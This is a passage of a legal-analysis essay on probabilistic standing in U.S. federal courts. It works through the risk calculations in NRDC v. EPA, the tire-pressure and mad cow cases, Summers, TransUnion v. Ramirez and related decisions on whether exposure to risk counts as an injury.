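NRDC's expert, Sasha Madronich, estimated that the new methyl bromide would cause more than 10 deaths, 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts. Judge Raymond Randolph, writing for the court in March, doubted these figures because they covered 145 years, depended on further exemptions that EPA might never seek, and may have covered the whole world rather than just the United States. But he accepted them for the sake of argument. Ten deaths among 293 million people over 145 years came to an annual risk of death of 1 in 4.2 billion per person. He also quoted an expert for the methyl bromide industry, who said that even if NRDC's members were immortal, they could expect to wait about 12,000 years for the first death among them.

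Randolph concluded that the risk was trivial. NRDC also argued that its members would have to take extra precautions against the sun. Citing *Lyons*, the chokehold case, Randolph answered that such precautions would be irrational given the odds.

His footnotes contain two mistakes. To check the 12,000-year figure, he counted the members' deaths over 100 years but treated them as deaths over 145 years. The correct figure is about 8,700 years, which would be unlikely to change his conclusion. More importantly, he wrote that an American had a 1 in 21 million chance of nonfatal skin cancer "over the next 145 years", but that is the chance in a single year. Two thousand cancers among 293 million people is a chance of about 1 in 146,500 over the whole period.

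The table below uses Madronich's estimates to redo the calculations under the opinion's assumptions that the population stays constant and every case occurs in the United States. It also holds NRDC's membership at 490,274.

| Harm | Cases | Chance per person per year | Chance per person over 145 years | Cases among NRDC members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 | 1 in 4.2 billion | 1 in 29 million | 0.02 |
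| Nonfatal skin cancer | 2,000 | 1 in 21 million | 1 in 146,500 | 3.3 |
| Cataract | 700 | 1 in 61 million | 1 in 419,000 | 1.2 |

The judges therefore already had evidence in March that about three members would get skin cancer. But Randolph had calculated only how many members would be expected to die, and death was the rarest of the three harms.

### From a year to a lifetime

NRDC asked the judges to reconsider. Reva Rubenstein, the EPA expert who had built the model both sides used, told them that expressing the risk per year was not practical and that a lifetime figure was more appropriate. The industry's expert put the lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and EPA put it at 1 in 129,000. In the D.C. Circuit's second *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* opinion (2006), Randolph wrote that this risk was enough for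 standing and that two to four of NRDC's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule.

A risk of 1 in 200,000 would mean about 2.5 cancers among the 490,274 members, and a risk of 1 in 129,000 would mean 3.8. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one member gets cancer is between 91% and 98%. The judges had moved from a 1 in 4.2 billion chance to a near certainty by changing the harm they counted, the period and the number of people. Counting nonfatal cancers instead of deaths made the risk 200 times as large, and counting a lifetime instead of a year multiplied it by another 100 or more.

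Switching to a lifetime figure was right, because the rule covered a single year's production and what matters to a member is the total harm that this production might do to her. A judge can always make the risk look smaller by choosing a shorter period. The chance of skin cancer per person per day, for example, was about 1 in 8 billion. But a lifetime figure doesn't show when the harm will occur. These cancers might appear decades later, and vague timing had counted against the plaintiffs in *Lujan*.

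Counting the whole membership is harder to justify. NRDC needed only one member who could have sued alone, and each member's risk would have been 1 in 200,000 whatever the group's size. Randolph called that risk sufficient, then counted the likely victims in the next sentence without explaining whether the count was necessary. If the individual risk was enough, almost any American could have sued, since everyone lives under the same ozone layer. But if standing depended on the expected number of cancers across the membership, NRDC had standing because of its size, since a club with 1,000 members would have had less than a 1% chance of a single cancer.

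The judges expressly declined to decide whether a quantitative approach was appropriate at all. NRDC lost on the merits because the judges held that the treaty members' later decisions about critical uses were not law that an American court could enforce.

### Mad cow disease

Other federal appeals courts had been more willing to treat a risk as an injury. In *Baur v. Veneman* (2003), the Second Circuit considered Michael Baur's challenge to a federal policy that let slaughterhouses process "downed" cattle, animals too sick or injured to stand. Baur ate beef and feared mad cow disease. People can catch a form of the disease from infected meat, and that form is always fatal. At the time, nobody had found the disease in American cattle.

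The Second Circuit voted two to one to let the suit proceed. It held that exposure to a serious enough risk of disease could itself count as an injury, and that the probability a plaintiff must show falls as the severity of the harm rises. The majority limited its ruling to suits over food and drug safety. It also relied on the early stage of the case, the government's own statements that downed cattle were more likely to carry the disease, and the fact that the risk came from an established federal policy.

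Judge Rosemary Pooler objected in dissent that this reasoning would let any citizen sue NASA for doing too little to stop meteorites. Randolph quoted her approvingly in March 2006. The comparison is unfair to the majority in one respect, because federal inspectors approve meat for sale, whereas NASA has no comparable role in meteorite strikes. But she was right that the majority had not said how unlikely a fatal harm must be before a court should refuse to hear the case.

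The government announced the first American case of mad cow disease one week after the decision and soon banned downed cattle from human food. This made Baur's worry about the cattle look sensible, but it did not show that he had been likely to fall ill. There is still no known case of anyone catching the disease from American beef.

Randolph also addressed the broader claim that any increase in risk is an injury. If the chance of harm is 1 in 100 billion a year, he wrote, doubling it still leaves a trivial chance. In the same opinion, he accepted that a court might in some cases consider an event's probability and impact together. The D.C. Circuit judges therefore rejected the broader claim but did not quite reject *Baur*'s sliding scale.

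### The tire-pressure cases

After tire blowouts caused fatal accidents, Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring new cars to warn drivers when a tire was "significantly under inflated". The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's 2005 rule required a dashboard light in most cars to come on within 20 minutes after a tire fell 25% below the recommended pressure. Public Citizen, a consumer group with 130,000 members, argued that the law required more, and that some of its members would have accidents that a stricter rule would prevent.

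In the D.C. Circuit's first opinion in *Public Citizen v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2007), Judge Brett Kavanaugh accepted that a car crash is a concrete and particularized injury but questioned whether it was imminent. Public Citizen said that several hundred Americans a year would be injured, but nobody could tell which of 300 million people would be hurt, or when. If "several hundred" means 300, each person's annual chance of injury was one in a million, and Public Citizen could expect one of its members to be injured about every eight years.

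Kavanaugh refused to add the members' risks together, writing that 130,000 remote and speculative claims were no better than one. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with how the second methyl bromide opinion used NRDC's membership. He also rejected the idea, which the Second Circuit had accepted in *Baur*, that an increased risk is itself an injury. He thought a mere risk was "utterly abstract" and fell on everyone alike. He also argued that if a risk counted as a present injury, courts could no longer distinguish an imminent harm from one that might happen some day.

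His second reason is weaker than the others because, although everyone may bear the same risk from a tire rule, people who live beside a chemical plant bear more risk than people who live far away. His main worry, a practical one, was that almost anyone could challenge almost any regulation, since almost any regulation leaves people slightly less safe than some alternative would. He thought that Congress should deal with such complaints, and that people who were actually hurt could sue the carmakers afterwards.

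Kavanaugh wrote that if he had only the Supreme Court's decisions to follow, he would have dismissed the case. But the methyl bromide decision and *Mountain States Legal Foundation v. Glickman* (1996), which concerned logging limits and forest fires, bound the panel. From these he drew a test with two requirements:

1. The government's action must substantially increase the risk of harm.
2. The risk, including that increase, must amount to a substantial probability of harm.

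The first requirement excludes cases where the plaintiff already faces considerable danger and the government adds almost nothing to it. The second excludes cases like Randolph's, where the risk doubles but remains tiny. Kavanaugh gave no figure for "substantial" but said courts should interpret it very strictly.

NRDC probably would not have met this test. Roughly one American in five gets skin cancer at some point, so its members could easily have met the second requirement. But the rule added only 1 in 200,000 to that risk, which is a substantial increase only under a generous reading of the first requirement.

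Kavanaugh gave Public Citizen two weeks to produce better evidence. Its statistician compared the rule with one that would turn the light on at the minimum pressure that a tire-industry association recommended for a fully loaded car. He estimated that the government's choice raised each member's lifetime risk of death by 1.2 to 8.3 in 100,000 (about 1 in 83,000 to 1 in 12,000). Both the risk and the harm were greater than in NRDC. Among 130,000 people, the increase would mean about two to eleven additional deaths.

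The same three D.C. Circuit judges dismissed the case anyway in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2008), because they found the calculations unreliable, not because they ruled the claimed risk too small. They gave two reasons, either of which would have been enough. The statistician had included recalled tires, which usually fail because of a defect rather than low pressure. He had also counted the 58% of cars in which the alternative would give an earlier warning but ignored the 39% in which it would give a later one.

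The second error was serious, but correcting it would not necessarily have made the risk negligible. If an earlier warning does as much good in one car as a later warning does harm in another, the net benefit would be about a third (19/58) of what Public Citizen claimed. The lifetime risk of death would then be between roughly 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 37,000, a range that includes the figures that were enough for standing in NRDC. Removing the recalled tires would lower the risk further, though nobody told the court by how much.

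Public Citizen's other claims failed for more basic reasons. It argued that a driver who made only short trips might never see a warning that took 20 minutes to appear, but its statistician looked only at the length of commutes and ignored drivers' other trips. It also objected that the warning system did not have to work with every replacement tire. But it had told the agency that a list of compatible tires in the owner's manual would be acceptable, and it never estimated how much such a list would improve safety.

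Judge David Sentelle, who had wanted to dismiss the case in 2007, thought the argument over statistics proved his point. Congressional committees and agencies exist to examine such questions, he wrote, and judges who continued with "this idea of probabilistic harm" would come to resemble legislators. The judges had spent much of the opinion on whether the rule made drivers safer, a question close to the one they would have faced on the merits. This overlap is a drawback of measuring risk at the start of a case, though a court could reduce it by asking for less precision at that stage.

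### Seven hundred thousand members

The Supreme Court considered the statistics of large groups the following year. The U.S. Forest Service had exempted sales of fire-damaged timber on plots of up to 250 acres from a requirement to let the public comment first. Several environmental groups sued, including the Sierra Club, which had more than 700,000 members. One man, Ara Marderosian, had repeatedly visited the site of a planned sale at Burnt Ridge, in California, and intended to return. The government conceded that this was enough for standing. The two sides then settled the dispute over Burnt Ridge, but the groups continued to challenge the exemption itself.

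In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), five Supreme Court justices held that the groups no longer had standing. Their remaining witness, Jim Bensman, had visited many national forests and planned to visit more, but he named no site where a sale would affect him. Justice Scalia wrote that the national forests cover an area larger than Texas, and that there was a chance, but "hardly a likelihood", that Bensman would wander onto an affected plot.

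Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority should have considered the chance that at least one member would be harmed, rather than the risk to a particular member. The Forest Service admitted that it planned thousands more of these sales. If each of 700,000 members had one chance in 10,000 of using an affected plot, about 70 of them would do so, and the chance that none would is practically zero. Scalia did not dispute that some member was likely to be harmed. He called Breyer's approach a "hitherto unheard-of test" and held that a group must identify at least one member who has suffered or will suffer harm. He argued that courts would otherwise have to trust a group's own description of what its members do, and that a group with so many members should have no trouble finding one who meets the requirement.

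Breyer replied with everyday examples, as he later did in *Clapper*. He argued that a court would surely protect a person from someone who had attacked her, even if she could not say where the next attack would take place. He wrote that a threat can be realistic even if the plaintiff cannot supply "precise times, dates, and GPS coordinates". In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, an edited version of the opinions for students, Gillman, Graber and Whittington describe the disagreement as one between a stricter standard of imminent injury and a looser standard of realistic likelihood.

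Scalia had the better argument on these facts, because the Sierra Club needed only one more member with definite plans, and Marderosian had shown how easily a group could find one. But this reasoning does not suit cases like NRDC's. Nobody could have predicted which two to four members would get cancer from methyl bromide. They could not be identified even after diagnosis, because a tumor caused by the extra ultraviolet radiation looks like any other.

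*Summers* removed one of the two ways to defend the methyl bromide decision, though it did not overrule it. A group can no longer rely on the near certainty that one of its members will be hurt. NRDC could still name a member, since all of them faced the same risk, but it would have to argue that a 1 in 200,000 risk to that person is enough for standing. A review on Jotwell, a website where law professors discuss recent scholarship, said that many commentators had missed this rejection of "probabilistic standing", which may be the greatest impact of *Summers*.

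### Probability times magnitude

Some scholars think courts should look beyond the probability of harm. In *Standing's Expected Value* (2013), Jonathan Remy Nash argued that judges should consider expected value, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million has an expected value of $1,000. A person who is certain to lose $1,000 plainly has an injury in fact, and Nash saw no good reason to treat a person facing the 1 in 1,000 chance differently. On his view, many plaintiffs whom the Supreme Court has turned away because their injuries were too speculative should have had standing.

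F. Andrew Hessick argued in *Probabilistic Standing* (2012) that Article III sets no minimum probability of harm and that even a small risk should be enough for standing. Judges who agreed with him would need another way to avoid trivial suits, such as denying an injunction when the risk is slight.

Federal judges already use similar reasoning in negligence cases, where they may compare the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the accident it would prevent. In *Village of Elk Grove Village v. Evans* (1993), a dispute over building on a flood plain, Judge Richard Posner held that even a small probability of injury can support standing if the court's order would reduce that probability.

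Expected value would change how the D.C. Circuit's two cases compare. If a life is worth $10 million, a round figure of the kind federal agencies use, the deaths Madronich predicted amount to an expected loss of about 34 cents for each American. The deaths Public Citizen predicted amount to an expected loss of $120 to $830 for each member over a lifetime. A person who was certain to lose that much could sue in federal court, so on these numbers Public Citizen had the stronger claim to standing.

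Critics can object that almost every risk has some expected value, so nearly everyone could sue over nearly everything. Pooler raised this objection about the meteorites, and Kavanaugh raised it about regulation. Requiring a minimum expected value would partly answer it, but judges would have to choose the minimum, and nothing in Article III suggests one. Sentelle's objection would also remain, because legislators ordinarily decide how much society should spend to reduce small risks.

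The more serious difficulty is estimating the risk. Public Citizen's statistician had years of data on tire failures and still made mistakes large enough to lose the case. For an event that has never happened, experts may disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand or more. Multiplying their estimates by an enormous harm gives a very wide range of expected harms, and a plaintiff could obtain standing by choosing the expert with the highest estimate. A court could require evidence from a source other than the plaintiff's own witness, as the majority in *Baur* did when it relied on government statements. That would help plaintiffs if an agency has already studied the danger, but not if their complaint is that nobody has studied it.

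### Where the circuit tests stand

*Baur* and *Public Citizen* appear to remain good law in late 2026. In 2013, weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Clapper*, the Second Circuit relied on *Baur* to let NRDC sue over triclosan, a germ-killing chemical in soap. The D.C. Circuit applied *Public Citizen*'s two-part test in *Food & Water Watch v. Vilsack* (2015) and dismissed a challenge to new poultry inspection rules. The Ninth Circuit has also allowed suits over chemical exposure, holding in *NRDC v. EPA* (2013) that NRDC had standing to challenge the approval of AGS-20, a silver-based pesticide for treating fabrics.

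*Clapper* has affected these cases less than its strict language might suggest. Gallagher, in an article on environmental lawsuits after *Clapper*, argues that "certainly impending" has to be read alongside the decisions on probabilistic harm, and that it then requires much less than a 50% chance of harm. This fairly describes what the appeals courts have done, though the justices who joined the *Clapper* majority probably did not expect it.

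The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on either circuit's test. Judges also disagree about how demanding the word "substantial" is. Kavanaugh wanted a very strict reading in 2007, whereas Justice Jackson took a looser view in *Bost*. Kavanaugh joined the Supreme Court in 2018 and wrote its opinion in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the 2024 case in which doctors challenged relaxed federal rules on an abortion drug. The doctors argued in part that so many women took the drug that some would need emergency treatment from doctors in the group that sued. All nine justices found no standing. Kavanaugh wrote that federal law already protected doctors who refused to take part in abortions, and that the link between the relaxed rules and the doctors' other costs was too remote.

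## TransUnion v. Ramirez and the rule that risk alone does not support damages

In the tire-pressure case of 2007, Judge Brett Kavanaugh called a mere risk of harm "utterly abstract", but his court's earlier decisions kept him from dismissing the case on that ground. In 2021, as a Supreme Court justice, he wrote the majority opinion in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Under that decision, a person exposed to a risk of harm generally cannot get damages in federal court unless the harm happens or the exposure itself hurts her in some other way. To reach that conclusion, Kavanaugh had to address a sentence written five years earlier that seemed to support the opposite one.

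### Thomas Robins's profile

Spokeo ran a website that assembled profiles of individuals from many databases. Thomas Robins alleged that his profile described him as a married father in his fifties with a job, a graduate degree and a comfortable income, and that all of this was wrong. He sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires companies that compile consumer reports to follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible. A company that willfully violates the Act owes the consumer either his actual losses or statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 per violation, so a person who cannot prove a loss can still collect.

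The Ninth Circuit let Robins sue because Spokeo had allegedly violated his own rights and his interest in his credit information was personal. In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), Justice Alito wrote for six justices of the Supreme Court that this showed only that the injury was particularized, not that it was concrete. To judge whether an intangible harm is concrete, he looked to the judgment of Congress and to whether the harm closely resembles one that English or American courts have traditionally let people sue over.

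Alito added that a "bare procedural violation" of a statute is not enough, and he doubted that publishing a wrong zip code could hurt anyone. But he wrote that "the risk of real harm" can be concrete, and he sent the case back for the Ninth Circuit to decide whether Spokeo's alleged violations carried enough risk. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Sotomayor, saw no need to send it back. Robins was out of work when the profile appeared, and he said it made him look overqualified, expensive and tied down by a family. The Ninth Circuit held in 2017 that he had standing.

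Robins sued for damages, so when Alito told the lower court to measure the risk, he seemed to accept that a large enough risk could support such a claim.

### The alert at the car dealership

TransUnion is one of the three big American credit bureaus. In 2002 it began selling businesses an extra service that compared a customer's name with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, with whom Americans generally may not do business. The software compared only names, so it flagged Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, as a match for Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. Cortez sued in 2005 and won $50,000 for her losses plus $750,000 in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $100,000. The jurors also wrote a note on the verdict form urging TransUnion to overhaul its practices. TransUnion then required first and last names to match exactly and started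 calling people "potential" matches, but it still did not compare birth dates.

In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership with his wife to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told Ramirez that he could not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it instead. Ramirez asked TransUnion for his credit file, and the company sent him a copy that left out the terrorist list alert. The next day, TransUnion sent a separate letter telling him that his name was a potential match to a name on the list, but it did not include the summary of his legal rights that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires. Ramirez consulted a lawyer and canceled a trip to Mexico.

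Ramirez sued for himself and everyone else to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter between January 1 and July 26, 2011, a class of 8,185 people. Before trial, the two sides agreed that TransUnion had sent 1,853 of these people's reports to potential creditors during those seven months. The other 6,332 reports had stayed in its files. The jury's award came to $7,337.30 a person, of which $984.22 was statutory damages and the rest was punitive. For the whole class, that was a little over $60 million. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, bringing the total to about $40 million.

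### A letter in a desk drawer

Five justices held that the 6,332 class members could not recover anything for the inaccurate files. At the Ninth Circuit's figure of $4,921.10 a person, the ruling removed about $31 million of the $40 million award.

Kavanaugh began by comparing the plaintiffs' injuries to traditional harms. Physical and financial harms are plainly concrete. So are some intangible harms that courts have long recognized, such as damage to reputation, disclosure of private information and intrusion on a person's privacy. A plaintiff's injury must closely resemble a traditional harm but need not match it exactly. For the 1,853 class members, the traditional harm was defamation. TransUnion objected that "potential match" was misleading but not literally false. Kavanaugh answered that the harm of being labeled a potential terrorist is close enough to the harm of being labeled a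 terrorist.

The other 6,332 class members failed under the same comparison to defamation, because defamation requires publication. Kavanaugh wrote that a defamatory letter left in its writer's desk drawer harms nobody, "no matter how insulting the letter is". TransUnion had been equally careless with both groups, which differed only in whether a business had asked for their reports, but tort law often makes liability depend on that sort of luck.

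### The reckless driver

The 6,332 class members also argued that TransUnion had put them at risk, since it could have sent out the alerts at any time. They relied on the sentence about risk in *Spokeo*. Kavanaugh pointed out that Alito had cited *Clapper* for that sentence, and that the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, the surveillance case, wanted an injunction. A person facing a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask a court to stop the harm before it occurs. But a plaintiff needs standing for each form of relief separately, as the Court had held in Adolph Lyons's case, and damages compensate for harm that has already occurred.

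For damages, Kavanaugh adopted an argument from TransUnion's lawyers that he called "persuasive". Under this argument, a plaintiff exposed to a risk can sue if the harm eventually occurs, and has lost nothing if it does not. He gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver swerving across lanes. If the reckless driver hits her, she can sue him for the crash. If she gets home safely, that is normally "cause for celebration, not a lawsuit".

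He allowed one exception, for cases where exposure to the risk causes a separate concrete harm, but the 6,332 had no evidence of such a harm. His second reason for ruling against them was that they had not shown a large enough risk. They had not proved that businesses were likely to request their reports, or that TransUnion was likely to release them by accident.

The plaintiffs' best reply was that they were claiming damages for 46 months, but the agreement about who had received the reports covered only seven. If every seven-month period carried the same independent 23% chance that a person's report would be sent to someone, about 81% of the class would have had a report sent over 46 months. The real share was probably lower, because the same people often apply for credit in successive periods, and because the class members had all requested their files around the time of those seven months.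 Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but said the plaintiffs' lawyers should have contacted class members and proved it. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, and it also suggests that many of the 6,332 lost because nobody asked them whether they had applied for a loan.

The distinction between injunctions and damages can leave a plaintiff without a remedy when a statute authorizes only one of them. Several federal courts have read the Fair Credit Reporting Act as giving private plaintiffs no right to an injunction. Under that reading, a consumer who discovers a terrorist alert in her file before any lender sees it could show a risk that would support an injunction, but the Act would allow her to seek only damages, which Article III bars when the only harm is a risk.

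### Whether fear counts

In a footnote, Kavanaugh said that knowing about a risk of future physical, financial or reputational injury could cause a separate emotional harm now, but he took "no position on whether or how" that harm could be enough for standing. He mentioned a possible comparison with intentional infliction of emotional distress. That tort normally requires outrageous conduct and severe suffering, so few people exposed to an ordinary risk could meet its requirements if courts applied the comparison strictly.

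The class had not made this argument, and Kavanaugh thought it could not have, because nothing showed that the 6,332 even knew about the alerts. This is the least convincing part of his opinion. Everyone in the class had asked for a credit file, and TransUnion had then sent them a letter about a potential match with the Treasury list. The record lacked proof that anyone besides Ramirez had opened the envelope. For the same reason, the majority held that only Ramirez could sue over the missing information in the mailings.

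If courts decide that fear is enough for standing, they will have a line-drawing problem, because two neighbors may face the same danger but only the one who has read about it and loses sleep over it could sue. Since *Lyons* rules out fear as a ground for an injunction, such a decision would probably let frightened plaintiffs seek only damages. Federal appeals courts have addressed these questions mainly in suits over stolen data.

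### Thomas and Kagan in dissent

Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by the Court's three liberals, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan. He had set out most of his theory in a separate opinion in *Spokeo*. He argued that at common law, people could sue over a violation of their private rights without showing any further harm. A landowner, for example, could sue a man just for setting foot on his land. Only people suing over duties owed to the whole community had to prove special damage to themselves. In 1790, the First Congress likewise let copyright holders collect a fixed sum from infringers without proving a financial loss. The Act required TransUnion to be accurate about "the individual about whom the report relates", so in Thomas's view the company owed that duty to each class member, and breaching it was enough to give them standing.

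Justice Thomas also argued that the plaintiffs should win under the majority's own approach. In seven months, TransUnion had sent out reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 class members, or 22.6%. Thomas described this as nearly 25% and asked, "If 25 percent is insufficient, then, pray tell, what percentage is?" He also thought Justice Kavanaugh had misread Spokeo v. Robins, since Robins was seeking damages when the Court sent his claim back for the lower court to examine the risk more closely.

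On that last point Thomas is right, and Kavanaugh never explained why the Court would have ordered a pointless inquiry. The percentage is harder to assess, because it depends on when a court measures the risk. In January 2011, any member of the class faced roughly a 23% chance that a lender would see the alert by late July. By the time of trial, everyone knew that no lender had seen it in that period for 6,332 of them. Thomas judged the risk from the beginning of the period and Kavanaugh from the end. For an injunction, only Thomas's approach makes sense, because the outcome is not yet known. For damages, the majority's approach means that a risk can never be an injury by itself, however high it was, because the court either knows by then how things turned out or can wait to find out.

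Justice Elena Kagan wrote a shorter dissent, which Breyer and Sotomayor joined. She asked why it was speculative "that a company in the business of selling credit reports" would sell one. Unlike Thomas, she accepted that a plaintiff always needs a concrete harm or a real risk of one. But she thought Congress is better than courts at judging what causes harm. In her view, judges should override Congress's decision to allow a suit only when Congress could not reasonably have believed the suit would help to prevent or compensate the harm. She described the decision as the first to hold that Article III bars a specific class of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue.

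### What the older law did about harm that had not happened

Kavanaugh's test depends on history, and courts in the past did treat a danger as an injury when plaintiffs sought injunctions. English courts of equity heard suits called *quia timet*, Latin for "because he fears", in which a plaintiff asked the court to prevent a threatened harm. But they were cautious. In *Fletcher v. Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer complained about a heap of chemical waste upriver that would in time ooze a liquid able to ruin his paper. The judge required proof of imminent danger and very substantial damage. He refused the injunction but left the manufacturer free to return if the danger grew. The phrase "certainly impending" also comes from a suit to prevent harm. In the 1923 case that Breyer quoted in *Clapper*, Pennsylvania and Ohio sued to stop West Virginia from holding back natural gas that their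 residents relied on.

Damages for future harm were rare, but they did exist. In 1924 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard a dispute over a half-finished building that would block the light to a neighbor's windows once it was complete. The judges held, by three votes to two, that a court could award the neighbor damages in place of an injunction, although the building had not yet blocked any light. An 1858 statute gave courts that power, so the case is poor evidence of what American courts did at the founding. The harm was also close to certain, and the money replaced an order that the neighbor might otherwise have obtained. Still, the case shows that judges can value a future injury in money and treat the lawsuit as a real dispute.

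Assault looks like a better example for the 6,332 because it allows damages for a blow that never lands, but it compensates the victim's apprehension and not the risk. In an English case of 1348, a man beating on a tavern door at night struck at the tavern keeper's wife with a hatchet when she told him to stop. He missed, and the court awarded damages anyway. The victim has to see the blow coming, so someone who swings a hatchet at a sleeping man and misses has not assaulted him, despite putting him in great danger. Assault therefore fits Kavanaugh's exception for separate harms and gives some support to plaintiffs who know about a danger and fear it.

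The law of public nuisance came closer to treating danger itself as a wrong. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, listed making and selling fireworks as a common nuisance because they threatened thatched and timber houses. But the right to be free of such dangers belonged to the public, and normally only the government could enforce it. As Thomas explained in his *Spokeo* opinion, a private person had to show "special damage" beyond what everybody else suffered, because otherwise "every subject in the kingdom" could harass the offender with a separate suit. On this history, a danger that threatens everyone equally is a matter for public officials, however serious it is.

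Negligence is the closest parallel to what TransUnion did, and it favors the majority. A careless person who hurts nobody does not owe anybody damages, so the woman in Kavanaugh's highway example would lose in any American court. In a state court, she would lose because she could not prove an element of her claim, and a legislature could change that by statute. The Supreme Court instead made the result a limit on federal jurisdiction, which Congress cannot change. Thomas's examples of trespass and copyright show that in other areas, courts and legislatures had long allowed suits over violations that caused the plaintiff no loss. Thomas has the stronger historical argument on the general question of whether the invasion of a legal right was enough to sue, but Kavanaugh has the stronger one on whether careless exposure to a risk ever was.

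### The pipefitter and the asbestos

The Supreme Court decided a case about a much graver risk 24 years before *TransUnion*, without mentioning standing. Michael Buckley, a pipefitter for the New York commuter railroad Metro-North, spent about an hour each working day from 1985 to 1988 stripping insulation from pipes, often covering himself in dust that contained asbestos. His two experts put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos-related disease at 1% to 5% and 1% to 3%. He had no symptoms. The railroad admitted negligence, and Buckley sued for his emotional distress and the cost of future medical checkups.

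In *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997), seven Supreme Court justices ruled against Buckley on both claims. Justice Breyer wrote that the federal statute on injuries to railroad workers generally follows the common law, and that common-law courts, with few exceptions, did not compensate people without symptoms for fear of a disease. He thought judges and juries could not reliably tell whether an increase in a person's chance of dying of cancer from, say, 23% to 28% had caused genuine distress. Tens of millions of Americans had been exposed to carcinogens, and paying all of them for their worry might leave less money for those who later fell ill.

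Breyer acknowledged that courts compensate people for the fright of narrowly escaping an accident, citing older cases in which a train just missed the plaintiff or streetcars nearly collided. Under the "zone of danger" rule, a person can recover for emotional injury if a negligent defendant put them at immediate risk of physical harm, because "a near miss may be as frightening as a direct hit". The rule doesn't cover Kavanaugh's example because the woman is a quarter of a mile ahead of the reckless driver. If the driver had forced her off the road and left her shaken, many states would have let her sue.

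Buckley's claim for medical checkups was stronger, because the checkups cost money. The highest courts of New Jersey, Utah and California had allowed people without symptoms to recover the cost of monitoring after exposure to toxic chemicals. Breyer noted that those courts had limited the remedy, for example by suggesting a supervised fund that would pay for tests as they took place. Buckley wanted a lump sum of $34,200, or $950 a year for 36 years, while a group of asbestos manufacturers had been paying people who were already injured an average of about $12,500 to settle. The Supreme Court refused the lump sum but did not rule out a more limited form of payment. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, disagreed about the checkups.

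State courts have divided since then. A Justice Department brief in a later asbestos case, *Norfolk & Western Railway v. Ayers* (2003), lists decisions from Georgia, Texas and Alabama that relied on Buckley's case to reject claims for fear of cancer or for monitoring. In *Ayers*, the Supreme Court let workers with a present injury, the lung scarring called asbestosis, also recover damages for a genuine and serious fear of developing cancer.

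The outcome in Buckley's case supports the majority in *TransUnion*, but the justices' reasoning does not. They decided his claim over the exposure by interpreting a statute, which Congress could have written differently, and nobody suggested that he lacked a real dispute with his employer. That silence is weak evidence against the majority, because the Court does not consider itself to have decided points that nobody raised, and because Buckley claimed distress and expense as well as risk.

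Buckley's situation also tests Kavanaugh's assurance that time will tell whether a risk becomes actual harm. If he developed mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, he or his family could sue and prove the cause. Lung cancer would be harder to trace to asbestos because he had smoked for 15 years, and nobody could have traced a tumor to the methyl bromide in the *NRDC* case. When nobody can prove what caused an illness, a court that refuses damages for the risk will also refuse them for the illness, and the defendant never pays. Even a plaintiff who can prove the cause may find that the defendant no longer has the money to pay.

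### What Congress can still do

Congress can still give people the right to sue over a harm that exists in fact but that the law did not previously recognize. But it cannot "simply enact an injury into existence", a phrase Kavanaugh borrowed from another judge. He illustrated the difference with a factory in Maine that pollutes its neighbor's land in breach of a federal law. The neighbor can sue, but a resident of Hawaii cannot, even if Congress gives her a right to sue for fixed damages. The Hawaii resident still could not sue if Congress declared that every American has a personal right to clean air and may collect $100 from any business that breaks a pollution law anywhere in the country.

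The restriction applies to private plaintiffs in federal court, which leaves Congress several options. It can authorize injunctions for people who face a substantial and imminent risk, and it can use the power Justice Kennedy described in *Lujan* to spell out chains of causation. It can have an agency enforce the law, since the government need not show that anyone has been hurt. It can also require disclosure. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because they could not obtain information that a statute made public. Kavanaugh distinguished *Akins* because Ramirez's class had received its information, though in the wrong format, and he added that a plaintiff must suffer some adverse effect from going without the information. A law entitling the public to a hazard report would therefore be most useful to plaintiffs who could explain what they would have done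 after reading it.

Consumers with statutory claims but no concrete harm may still bring the same class actions in state court, because Article III does not bind state courts, even when they apply federal law. Defendants will be unable to move these cases to federal court. Thomas suggested in a footnote that TransUnion's victory might prove "pyrrhic" for this reason.

### Suing on the government's behalf

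A relator, a private plaintiff who brings a *qui tam* suit on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds, needs no injury of her own. The main American law allowing these suits is the False Claims Act of 1863, which punishes people who submit false bills to the United States. The relator must first give the government the complaint and the evidence, and the government then has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. She generally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if it does and 25% to 30% if it does not.

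Jonathan Stevens used the False Claims Act to sue his former employer, a Vermont state agency, for allegedly overstating the hours its staff had worked on federally funded projects. The alleged fraud had cost Stevens nothing. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens*, Scalia (2000) compared him to someone who buys a debt and sues to collect it. The Act in effect assigns part of the government's claim for damages to a relator such as Stevens, who can then rely on the government's injury. The reward Stevens stood to receive was not enough by itself, because a person who bets on a lawsuit also has a stake in it.

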